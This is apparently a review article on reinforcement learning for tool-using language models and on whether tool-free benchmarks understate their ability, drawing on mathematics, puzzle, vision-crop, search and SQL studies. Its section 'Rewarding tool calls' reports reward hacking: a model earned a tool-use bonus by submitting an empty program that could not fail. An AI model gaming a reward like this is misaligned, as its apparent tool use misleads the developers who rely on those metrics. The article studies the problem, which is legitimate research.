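| Source | Starting model | Text only | With code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1% | 50.5% | 28.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.0% | 67.0% | 27.0 |
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
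| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 68.7% | 76.2% | 7.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 69.2% | 73.5% | 4.3 |

Running code raised scores less for models that were already better at reasoning in text alone. A plausible explanation is that models with long chains of thought already calculate fairly reliably and catch many of their own mistakes. The upper limit of 100% doesn't explain the smaller gains, since a model scoring 69% could still gain 31 points.

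Some of the pattern may come from weak baselines. The 50.0% in the third row comes from a separate text-only project that started from a model closely related to ReTool's. Against that score, ReTool's advantage would be 17 points instead of 27. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the two models in each row were trained differently, so the gaps don't strictly measure the effect of tools. Still, five comparisons in the same order give some reason to doubt that the largest gains would carry over to stronger models.

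### Rewarding tool calls

A bonus for using tools is an obvious fix when a model uses them too little, but it can reward calls that do nothing. Song and colleagues tested a reward from an earlier project that gave a bonus for successful tool calls when the final answer was correct. In one case, the model could answer a question about an image without running code. It gave the correct answer, 5, and submitted a program containing only a comment that no code was needed. Because nothing in the program could fail, the training log recorded a tool success rate of 100%, and the model received the bonus.

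Giving the tool-use bonus only for correct answers did not prevent empty tool calls, because the model could get the answer right without the tool and then add an empty call. Across seven benchmarks, the bonus increased the average number of turns from 1.42 to 2.26 and lowered average accuracy from 66.8% to 65.6%, compared with a reward for the answer and its format alone.

Song and colleagues replaced it with a bonus that depends on how hard the question is. They multiply the share of calls that succeed by

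d = σ(4 · (0.5 − μ)) − 0.2

where μ is the share of the model's attempts at that question that were correct, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If every attempt fails, d is 0.68. If half succeed, it is 0.3. Above about 85% it becomes negative, so calls on easy questions cost the model something. A wrong answer halves the result. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies to each turn in which the code fails.

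Average accuracy rose to 68.1%, a modest gain over rewarding only the answer and its format. The formula makes the loophole less rewarding but doesn't close it, because an empty program would apparently still count as a successful call on a hard question.

AgentMath also rewards tool calls. A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 + 0.01 × the number of calls, with the bonus capped at 1. Luo and colleagues say this encourages efficient tool use, but the bonus grows with every call up to the 90th. The average number of calls rose only from 27 to 31, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited this much. Still, the share of responses with code rose from 70% to 95%, and the bonus makes it hard to tell how much of that increase was useful.

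### What changes during training

Xu and Wang examine a simpler case more closely in *Learning to Use Tools* (August 2026). They use Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The only tool is a calculator, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to use the calculator. During reinforcement learning, calculator calls rose from less than one per rollout to about one.

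The model also attempted each puzzle 16 times. After training, it solved many more puzzles on all 16 attempts, but the puzzles it had never solved before training mostly remained unsolved. The best method tested was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. On 1,024 new puzzles, it raised the single-attempt success rate from 35.8% to 66.0%, but the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%.

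This is expected, since a group of rollouts that all fail contributes nothing to learning. DAPO discarded 60.7% of groups as uninformative. A run with plain GRPO collapsed after about 30 steps. Xu and Wang attribute the collapse partly to keeping the uninformative groups, although the run also used different sampling settings.

In one puzzle, the model had to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. The version trained without a calculator failed all 16 times, and the version trained with one succeeded four times. In the successful rollout that the paper prints, the model worked out (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) in text and used the calculator only to confirm it.

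Rewarding only correct answers does not always increase tool use. ReTool's model came to write code in nearly every response, but CodeDance's model took fewer turns after training with a reward for the answer and its format, and Li and colleagues' model did not use the interpreter at all under ToRL's method. Whether tool use rises or falls seems to depend on how often the model tries a tool early in training and whether those attempts succeed more often than plain reasoning.

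### Larger models with many tools

Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi models also combine imitation with reinforcement learning, but Moonshot handles very long rollouts differently from AgentMath. Kimi K2.5 runs agents in parallel, which reduces waiting but probably makes credit harder to assign, because a single result depends on the decisions of several agents.

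## The view that tests without tools understate what these models can do

A model can count the whole numbers up to 10,000 that are divisible by the sum of their digits in text, though slowly. If the limit is ten million, checking every number in text takes far more tokens than a model can write in one attempt, while a Python loop only needs a different upper limit. Cases like this are the strongest reason to think that tests without tools understate what models can do. When a solution is too long to write out, better reasoning won't produce it in a tool-free test, however good the model becomes at solving the problem with tools.

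Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, turned this argument into two theorems and tested it on competition mathematics.

### Which solutions a model can produce

For a question x, a model gives a probability p(y | x) to every possible rollout y. Lin and Xu call the set of rollouts with a probability above zero the model's support:

supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

They start from a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in text alone. If q is the model before training and π is the model after it, then

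supp(π) ⊆ supp(q)

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a solution the model never generates, so a correct solution whose probability starts at zero stays at zero. Wu and colleagues call this limit an "invisible leash".

Taken literally, the leash is very long. Language models normally give every token at least a minute probability, so nearly any text is in the support, including solutions that the model would not write in a billion attempts. Lin and Xu therefore use the empirical support, which contains only rollouts whose probability reaches a threshold ε:

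supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

The leash theorem doesn't hold under this definition. Reinforcement learning can raise a rollout's probability from below ε to well above it, so text-only training can add to the empirical support. Lin and Xu's theorem doesn't depend on the leash theorem, though, because it compares a model with a tool to the same model without one.

### An answer the model has to guess

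The theorem is that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the text-only model has a strictly smaller empirical support than the model with the tool. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box from cryptography that returns m random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated.

Suppose the problem is to report the oracle's bits for a given input. A model that can call the oracle copies out the answer. A model that can't call it has no rule to follow, so it has to guess, and it gets all m bits right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For a rollout y* that contains the right bits, this gives

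q_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) · 2⁻ᵐ

If m is 20 and the model with the tool writes y* 30% of the time, the text-only model writes it about three times in ten million attempts. With a threshold of 1%, y* is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model. Better reasoning would not help the text-only model, because the task gives it nothing to reason about.

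Most real computations are unlike the oracle. Lin and Xu give the hash function SHA-256 as a practical counterpart, but it has a published procedure that a model could in principle work through in text. The oracle is more like a search engine, as they point out in an appendix, because a model that doesn't know a fact and can't look it up has to guess. Many of the questions that *SearchArt* generates for search training are of this kind.

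The proof must also show that the model loses no solutions when it is given the tool. Lin and Xu argue that the model can always choose not to call the tool. This keeps the probability of every text solution above zero, but the theorem requires it to stay above ε. Suppose a model writes one text solution 2% of the time, and ε is 1%. If offering an interpreter leads the model to write code in 60% of its attempts, that solution may fall to 0.8% and drop out of the empirical support. Models do get distracted in this way. In *SimpleTIR*, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored far lower on MATH500 with an interpreter than without one. The theorem therefore holds for an ideal model that ignores tools whenever they would not help, but real models may lose some solutions.

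### A loop over ten million cases

For a code interpreter, it matters more whether a model could do the same computation in text. Lin and Xu treat two rollouts as the same strategy if they carry out the same core algorithm, whether in Python or in words. A strategy is in the model's feasible support under a token budget B if the model has a nonzero probability of carrying it out in at most B tokens. The budget covers the prompt, the model's text and all tool input and output.

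The count up to ten million fits into one line of Python:

sum(n % sum(map(int, str(n))) == 0 for n in range(1, 10**7 + 1))

The program takes a few dozen tokens to write, and its output is a single number. Working in text, the model has to write something like "3,141: digits sum to 9, 9 × 349 = 3,141, yes" for every case. Even at an optimistic 10 tokens per number, the count takes 100 million tokens. Within the 16,384-token limit Lin and Xu used in their experiments, the model would check about 1,600 numbers.

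Their second theorem generalizes this. Carrying out the algorithm in text takes more tokens as the problem grows, while writing the program takes an almost constant number. For any token budget, there is some problem size at which the program fits but the text version does not.

The theorem is about strategies, though, and a test scores answers. One of Lin and Xu's own examples shows why this matters. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The problem asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. The model reduced this to the equation

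m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

where x is a / (a + b). It then wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs, and the program returned 940.

The problem can be solved without doing 10,000 numerical searches, which would be hopeless in text. As x goes from 0 to 1, the left side goes from nπ/6 to mπ/6. If one of m and n is below 6 and the other is above 6, the left side must equal π somewhere in between. A little more work rules out all other pairs, which leaves 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. A model that found this argument would get the right answer without tools, so a tool-free test can show an improvement in reasoning on this problem.

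The theorem also establishes only that some problems have no short solution in text, and leaves open how common they are. Its bounds are on the number of tokens and don't account for running time. The one-line program takes several seconds for ten million numbers but would take hours for ten billion, and most training sandboxes would stop it before it finished.

A token budget also limits a single context more than it limits text-only systems in general. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to solve puzzles without external tools in which each step has its own context. The model sees only the current state of the puzzle, then writes one move and the next state. This removes the limit on length, although the harness now does some of the bookkeeping.

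### Does the gap appear in practice?

Lin and Xu used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two versions of Qwen3-8B, one that could run Python and one that worked in text alone. Both versions went through 10,000 mathematics problems three times, with eight rollouts per problem. Lin and Xu tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on Omni-MATH-512, which contains the 512 hardest problems with answers a program can reliably check, taken from a larger olympiad collection.

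They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 256. If the tool only made the model more consistent, the text-only model should catch up as k grows. Similarly, earlier research on text-only training had found that the untrained model eventually overtook the trained one.

| Test | Text, k = 1 | Python, k = 1 | Text, k = 256 | Python, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
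| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Even with 256 attempts, the text-only model does not catch up with the model that uses Python. On the AIME, the difference at 256 attempts is only two problems out of 30 in 2024 and three in 2025, so Omni-MATH-512 is better evidence. There the gap hardly shrinks, from 15.4 points with one attempt to 13.7 with 256. The model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model missed in all 256 attempts, while the text-only model solved about nine (1.8%) that the model with Python missed.

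This is good evidence that a tool-free test can miss a lot of what a model can do, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't find the missing solutions by reasoning in text. The text-only model's score on Omni-MATH-512 was still rising when the test ended, from 65.8% at 128 attempts to 68.4% at 256, so more attempts would have solved more problems. The limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt probably also lowered the text-only model's score more, since reasoning in text tends to be longer.

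It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from training. The pass@k chart labels the model with Python as trained by reinforcement learning, but labels the text-only model "Qwen3 8B". Lin and Xu say elsewhere that their baseline is the version trained in text. If the chart shows the original model instead, the gap includes the effects of both the training and the tool.

### Problems that need insight

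Python might help only on problems that are mostly computation. To test this objection, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the "algorithmic friendliness" of every Omni-MATH-512 problem from 1 to 5, based on the problem and the idea behind its solution. A 5 means a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly. A 3 means computation works only after a significant mathematical insight, and a 1 means computation can't solve the problem, for instance because it asks for a proof.

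Most problems fell in the middle of the scale. As expected, Python helped most on problems scoring 4 or above, but even on those scoring 2.5 or below, its advantage was about 9 points at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu conclude that the benefits extend to problems that need abstract insight. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, another study, also claims "domain-general benefits".

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Every problem in the set has an answer that a program can check, so a model can score without proving anything. Code is useful for finding an answer by experiment, even if the intended solution is a proof.

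One of the paper's examples looks like a case of this. The problem asks for the largest λ such that, for any positive numbers p, q, r and s, at least one of two cubic equations built from them has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model guessed √3 from a simple case, used Python to find the roots in a few others, and then wrote what Lin and Xu describe as a rigorous algebraic proof. The answer is right, but the proof wrongly claims that |b|/|a| is above √3 for every root that isn't real, because it treats a term as positive when that term is negative for any negative a. The cubic z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01 has the form in the problem, but its roots −1 ± 0.1i have a ratio of only 0.1. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a correct answer to an "abstract" problem is poor evidence of insight.

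### Having a tool and being trained to use it

Lin and Xu's theorems compare a model that has a tool with one that doesn't. They would apply equally to a model never trained to use tools, so they don't show how much the training adds.

One experiment bears on this indirectly. The trained model tended to reason at length and use Python only near the end, so Lin and Xu tried to encourage earlier use. They first added a reward bonus for early code, but training collapsed because GRPO only compares rollouts with each other. When all eight rollouts are correct, tiny differences in the bonus determine their advantages, and about half get a negative advantage just because their code came later than average.

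They then added the bonus directly to the advantage and capped it, so that correct rollouts never count as failures. The model now made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem on the 2025 AIME rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy did not change noticeably, so for this model, using the interpreter earlier and more often added little to the benefit of learning to use it at all.

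### Apple's puzzles, with and without Python

Researchers at Apple had started a more public argument about the same issue two months earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size and no tools. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves N disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, with the collapse beginning at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

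Some critics blamed the collapse on the test. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, proposed calling it an "agentic gap". *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000.

The token budget can explain failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but the models also failed on puzzles that fit well within it. Eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40, and they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also puts the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet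 and DeepSeek V3.1 at roughly seven to eight disks, in tests where no answer was cut short.

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave models the same puzzles with a Python interpreter. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, along with the versions of both that don't write a long chain of thought. They only prompted the models to write a program and did no extra training. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded at the largest size, N = 13, for DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

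| Puzzle | R1, text | R1, Python | V3, text | V3, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks World | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Results on Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, support the view that tests without tools understate ability. Without tools, both models score zero. With Python, R1 solves the puzzle every time and V3 only once. Even at N = 5, where both can solve it in text, R1 succeeded four times and V3 three times, so a test without tools shows little of the difference between them.

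The River Crossing scores are hard to believe. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat, which holds three people when there are more than three pairs. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) contains a proof that a version with slightly looser rules has no solution for six or more pairs in such a boat, so the stricter puzzle has none either. Yet R1 supposedly solved the stricter puzzle four times out of five for 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Either the boat was larger than reported or the program that checked the answers was wrong.

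All four models failed Checker Jumping at every size tested, even with Python. This is surprising because the board has only 140 possible arrangements with three checkers of each color, so a simple search program would find the solution almost instantly. The models may have written bad programs, or the grading software may have rejected correct answers.

The Tower of Hanoi result is more convincing, because beginner programming courses teach the solution. The improvement came from running the program. Song and colleagues also had the model write code and then trace through it in text without running it. R1 solved the seven-disk puzzle in three of five attempts this way, compared with five of five when it answered directly, and it never solved the nine-disk puzzle.

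Shojaee and colleagues left out the tools because programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct program is weak evidence that a model can follow a chain of logical steps. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The Tower of Hanoi scores support their argument, since all four models, reasoning or not, got a perfect score with Python. But a score of zero without tools would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a deployed model can solve the puzzle for them.

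### Errors that add up

If the models fail long before they run out of tokens, something else must limit them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that small errors build up over a long chain of exact steps, and that each step becomes more error-prone as the chain grows. Under their model, the chance of getting all d steps right is at most

exp(−ε₀d − γd² / 2L)

Here ε₀ is the starting error rate, and γ/L is how much it rises with each step. With the values fitted for GPT-4o, this gives 78% for 10 steps, 51% for 22 and 35% for 30.

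Researchers tested 12 models, including o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.5, on puzzles that involve reordering a list by swapping neighboring items. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% working only in text and 76–94% when they could call an exact solver. Accuracy in text fell below 50% at 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model. Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

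*The Deterministic Horizon* says in its plain-language summary that training models harder does not repair the collapse, but the evidence is one 8B model, which gained 0.9 points after Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples. They did not try reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that larger models and more data are needed to settle the matter. If the claim held in general, it would greatly strengthen the case that tool-free tests miss some abilities however much reasoning improves.

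The limit also depends heavily on the task. Guo and colleagues put it at 29 steps for DeepSeek-R1, but in Song and colleagues' tests the same model solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves, in all five attempts without tools. The puzzle's regular pattern probably makes it easier to keep track of than an arbitrary list. In the list puzzles, the models only had to call a ready-made solver correctly. A model that had to write its own search program would probably gain less from tool use.

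## The view that tests without tools still capture most of the ability

Training a model to use a tool may mostly improve abilities that don't depend on the tool. To answer the question about Sweden's gold medals, a model has to work out which figures it needs and check that the total covers the right events, whether it searches or answers from memory. Rewarding correct answers strengthens these general habits too, so much of the improvement could come from better habits and little from better search calls. A test without tools would then measure most of the improvement, even if people always use the model with tools.

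Lin and Xu's experiments don't rule this out, because they don't show how well the model trained with Python would do without it.

The best evidence for this view comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and a single tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. A model might use it to read a distant street sign in a photograph.

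### Splitting the improvement in two

Ma and colleagues saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training and tested every copy twice on the same questions. In the tool-free test, the model got only the image and the question. In the tool-enabled test, the prompt also described the crop tool, and the model could call it or ignore it. If A₀(t) is the tool-free accuracy at checkpoint t and A₁(t) is the tool-enabled accuracy, the tool gap is

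G(t) = A₁(t) − A₀(t)

and it follows that

A₁(t) − A₁(0) = [A₀(t) − A₀(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)]

The change in the tool-enabled score equals the change in the tool-free score plus the change in the tool gap. This is true by arithmetic, whatever the model has learned. The experiment shows whether the tool-free score or the tool gap changes more. If the gap stays constant, the tool-free test captures the entire improvement.

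### Rescued and lost answers

A tool can also make a model fail a question it would otherwise get right, for instance if the model crops the wrong part of the image. Ma and colleagues therefore split the gap into four terms, depending on whether the model is right without tools and whether it calls the tool when it has one. The table illustrates this split with invented numbers for 100 questions.

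| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 53 | 69 |
| Rescued after a call | +15 | +8 |
| Rescued without a call | +1 | +1 |
| Lost after a call | −5 | −3 |
| Lost without a call | −2 | −1 |
| Right with tools | 62 | 74 |

Before training, this model gets 53 questions right and 47 wrong without tools. With access to the tool, it gets 16 of those 47 right, 15 after calling the tool and one without calling it. It also gets seven of the 53 wrong, five after a call and two without. The score with tools is 53 + 15 + 1 − 5 − 2 = 62, so the tool gap is nine points.

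An answer can change even when the model doesn't call the tool, because the tool's description is part of the prompt and may affect how the model reasons. Ma and colleagues call this description the schema and caution that these two terms don't isolate its causal effect.

After training, the tool-enabled score is 12 points higher. The tool-free score rose by 16 points, and the gap shrank by four. The model hasn't necessarily become worse at using the tool, because it has only 31 failures left to rescue. To separate these possibilities, Ma and colleagues write each term as a product of three factors. For answers rescued after a call, these are

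P(fails without tools) × P(calls the tool, given failure) × P(right, given failure and a call)

If the model calls the tool on 30 of the 47 questions it fails without tools, and gets half of those right, the product is 0.47 × 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15 questions in 100. A fall in the first factor means the model has improved without tools, and a fall in the last means its tool calls correct a smaller share of the failures on which it tries them.

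### Training two models to zoom

Ma and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and the newer Qwen3-VL with 8 billion. Of the two, Alibaba had previously trained only Qwen3-VL to use the crop tool. Ma and colleagues used GRPO for 1,600 parameter updates on about 15,000 images with questions, and the reward depended only on the final answer. They took roughly 80% of the questions from collections of high-resolution images to encourage zooming. They did not update the part of the network that encodes images.

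They then tested 21 checkpoints of each model on six benchmarks about small details in large images. The table gives the average results at the start and end of training, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, start | Qwen2.5-VL, end | Qwen3-VL, start | Qwen3-VL, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Tool-enabled accuracy | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
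| Tool gap (points) | −6.4 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Failures rescued, when the model calls | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Right answers lost, when the model calls | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

A test without tools would have shown most of the progress made by Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Qwen2.5-VL gained 23.4 points with tools and 15.0 without them. Qwen3-VL improved more without tools (16.3 points) than with them (13.0 points).

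Ma and colleagues summarize this with a tool share. They add up the size of the change in the gap throughout training, do the same for tool-free accuracy, and divide the first total by the sum of both. The share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. It ignores the direction of the changes. Qwen3-VL's gap shrank, which reduced its improvement with tools, so the 0.22 doesn't mean that better tool use produced 22% of that improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL, the change in the gap from start to end accounts for 36% of the gain, slightly more than its share of 0.30.

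Training mostly taught the models to avoid errors caused by the tool. At first, when Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could answer without it, it got 40% of them wrong. By the end of training, this had fallen to 4%. Both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL hardly changed in how well they used the tool to correct answers they got wrong without it, and for both models the confidence intervals at the start and end overlap. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool instead of mastering it.

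A tool-free test can't measure this reduction in harm, because the harm only occurs when the model has the tool. Most of the change in Qwen2.5-VL's gap came from removing its initial 6.4-point disadvantage. But once the harm is mostly gone and the tool corrects few answers, the two scores are close. At the end of training, the tool-free score was two points below the tool-enabled score for Qwen2.5-VL and five points below for Qwen3-VL, so it was also a reasonable guide to the level of tool-enabled performance.

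The rescue rates are harder to interpret, because the questions a model still fails after training tend to be the difficult ones. Ma and colleagues therefore also looked at the questions each model had failed at the start. On these, tool calls led to correct answers much more often after training. But the rate barely rose on the questions the model still couldn't answer without tools, which suggests that much of the apparent progress came from questions where it no longer needed the crop.

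They also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without tools both before and after training, and failed with the tool as well. The model didn't call the tool in 271 cases. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these and judged that it clearly should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 cases with a call, it cropped the wrong area 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times. The other ten questions were still too hard with the right area enlarged. Most of these failures were therefore mistakes in using the tool, which better training might correct. If it did, the tool gap would widen, and a tool-free test wouldn't measure that part of the progress.

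### The same training without the tool

The tool-free improvement could still have come from practice with the tool, if zooming in on details taught the models where to look. To test this, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool and compared tool-free scores. The version of Qwen2.5-VL trained without the tool reached 64.4%, compared with 63.6% for the version trained with it. For Qwen3-VL, the scores were 67.8% and 68.1%. Over the 21 checkpoints, the two versions differed by less than two points on average. (The paper's table of confidence intervals gives 69.3% for the tool-trained Qwen3-VL, so the difference there may be 1.5 points and not 0.3.)

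This result supports the view, but the tool-free test captured most of the improvement because most of it had little to do with the tool. Practice with the tool did not noticeably improve or damage what the models could do without it.

Practice with the tool did change how Qwen2.5-VL behaved when it had the tool. The version trained without it almost stopped calling it, so its calls corrected few wrong answers and made few right answers wrong. In another variant, a correct answer earned a bonus of 0.1 if the model had called the tool. That version called the tool more, which corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool before this training, behaved similarly under all three kinds of training.

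Test results also depend on how the tester removes the tool. Ma and colleagues tested the models before training with a prompt that described the tool but forbade its use. Accuracy was 5.8 points lower for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points lower for Qwen3-VL than with a prompt that didn't mention the tool. A test run this way would overstate the tool's value, because part of the gap would come from the confusing prompt.

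### What a crop can add

Cropping is a favorable case for this view because every pixel in the crop was already in the original image, so a model that processed the original well enough could in principle do without the tool. However, models often shrink large images before encoding them, and a crop can then restore lost details.

*Tool-to-Self* (2026) describes a way to tell these cases apart. The researchers collect questions that a model gets right only with the tool, then run the tool again on images reduced to the resolution that the model's encoder receives. If the evidence is still visible in the crop, the model already had the information and failed to use it. If it isn't, the original crop supplied information that the model's input lacked.

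They also trained the same model on the same questions with and without tools. Training with the tool improved tool-free answers only where the model already had the information. At the peak, about 19% of these questions were answered correctly without tools by the tool-trained model but missed by the other model. That share then fell to 14%. They call this effect "real but limited and unstable". It doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' control, because the 19% leaves out questions on which the model trained without tools did better, and these could cancel much of the advantage in an average.

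Other researchers have tried to train the benefit of zooming into a model. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) had strong models write questions and answers about small crops, then trained weaker models to answer them from the full image with a box drawn around the relevant area. The trained models were given no box at test time. Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 76.5% on four benchmarks without a tool and 79.1% with a zoom tool. After reinforcement learning on 74,000 of these examples, it averaged 81.9% without a tool. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) reports a similar transfer with a different training method, but limits its conclusions to zooming.

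The trained model wasn't tested with the zoom tool, so the 81.9% doesn't show whether zooming could still help. Wei and colleagues' benchmark, ZoomBench, gives a better idea by asking 845 questions twice, once with the full image and once with the correct crop. The original model scored 37.9% on full images and 63.1% on crops, and the trained model scored 58.1% and 73.4%. Training therefore cut the difference from 25 points to 15. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger commercial model, still had a difference of 19 points. A model with a zoom tool would probably gain less than it does from the correct crop, since it has to find the right area itself. The questions were also written to depend on small details. Even so, a test without tools can clearly miss a lot of a model's ability on tasks like this.

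### Larger models and longer training

Ma and colleagues' models are far smaller than the models people use as research assistants, and their training was short. It is unclear which way this biases the result. Stronger models might depend less on tools because they can do more unaided, or gain more from tools because they use them better.

Some evidence for the first possibility comes from *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026), which tested how well models find the relevant part of a codebase. Extra search tools helped a 32-billion-parameter model less than smaller ones, although it made better use of their results. It had usually already found the code with grep, a basic text search. Every model had grep, so the comparison isn't tool-free, but it suggests that a specialized tool may add less as models improve.

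*SpatialCLI* (2026) found a related pattern with tools for spatial reasoning. Models of three sizes scored within one point of each other on each benchmark when they used tools, but without tools the two larger models did much better than the smallest. A test without tools would have overstated how much the models differ when they use them.

The same study also found a case in which a tool-free test would have been misleading. When the researchers trained a model without tools, its tool-free score generally improved, but after about 100 steps its score with tools began to fall, apparently because it was losing the ability to use them. Developers who train with tools should be less likely to have this problem.

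### Looking for the same pattern in search and code

Search differs from cropping because it provides facts that the model may not contain. Jin and colleagues give this as the reason Search-R1 does better than reinforcement learning without search. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that Search-R1 searches on every question, even when it could have answered from memory, so a test without tools makes the model answer without searching, which it has learned not to do.

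Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this view for search in *MMSearch-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images using image and text searches, and reduced the reward for correct answers that used a search. After training, the model answered more questions correctly without searching. It also did better when the researchers forced it to search every time, so its queries or its reading of the results had improved too. Both general ability and tool use therefore seem to have contributed to the model's improvement.

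But a model that answers some questions without searching may still do poorly on a tool-free test, because the penalty may only have taught it not to search for answers it already knew. Wu and colleagues' results also show that search can raise scores much more than cropping does. Before training, the model averaged 21.9% from memory and 51.6% with two compulsory searches. After training, it reached 54.6% when it could choose whether to search. A tool-free score of about 22% would be a poor measure of a system that answers more than half the questions correctly with search. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that its search agent scored lowest of the systems compared when tested without tools, and attributes this to less reliance on memorized facts.

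*ReToolSQL* (2026) provides the scores needed to apply Ma and colleagues' identity directly to a database tool. The paper trained Google's open model Gemma 4 31B to translate questions into database queries and tested it on 1,534 questions.

| | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.69% | 71.71% | 2.02 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.14% | 73.66% | 3.52 |

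The score with tools rose by 1.95 points, while the tool-free score rose by only 0.45. The other 1.50 points, or 77% of the gain, came from a wider tool gap, which is the opposite of the result for cropping. But these changes amount to only about 30 questions with tools and seven without, so the exact split could easily be due to chance. The study also reports scores only for the start and end of training, and has no version trained without tools.

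Studies of code have mostly made a different comparison. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared four versions of a 7B mathematics model, before and after training, with text or code. Each trained version was tested in the format it was trained in, so the results can't separate what the model learned from the interpreter's contribution. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to judge other models' answers, using the same questions with code execution on or off. Code helped on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety. The benefit of a tool therefore depends on the task, but this result doesn't show how much of that benefit a test without tools would capture.

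Part of Ma and colleagues' result probably carries over to other tools, since untrained models can be very bad at using them. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models a calculator for school mathematics problems with irrelevant information mixed in. Qwen3-4B scored 85.4% when it reasoned in text and 52.1% with the calculator. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, fell from 90.7% to 76.6%. Their table shows an even larger drop for all three models on the original problems, although they present the result as a weakness under distraction.

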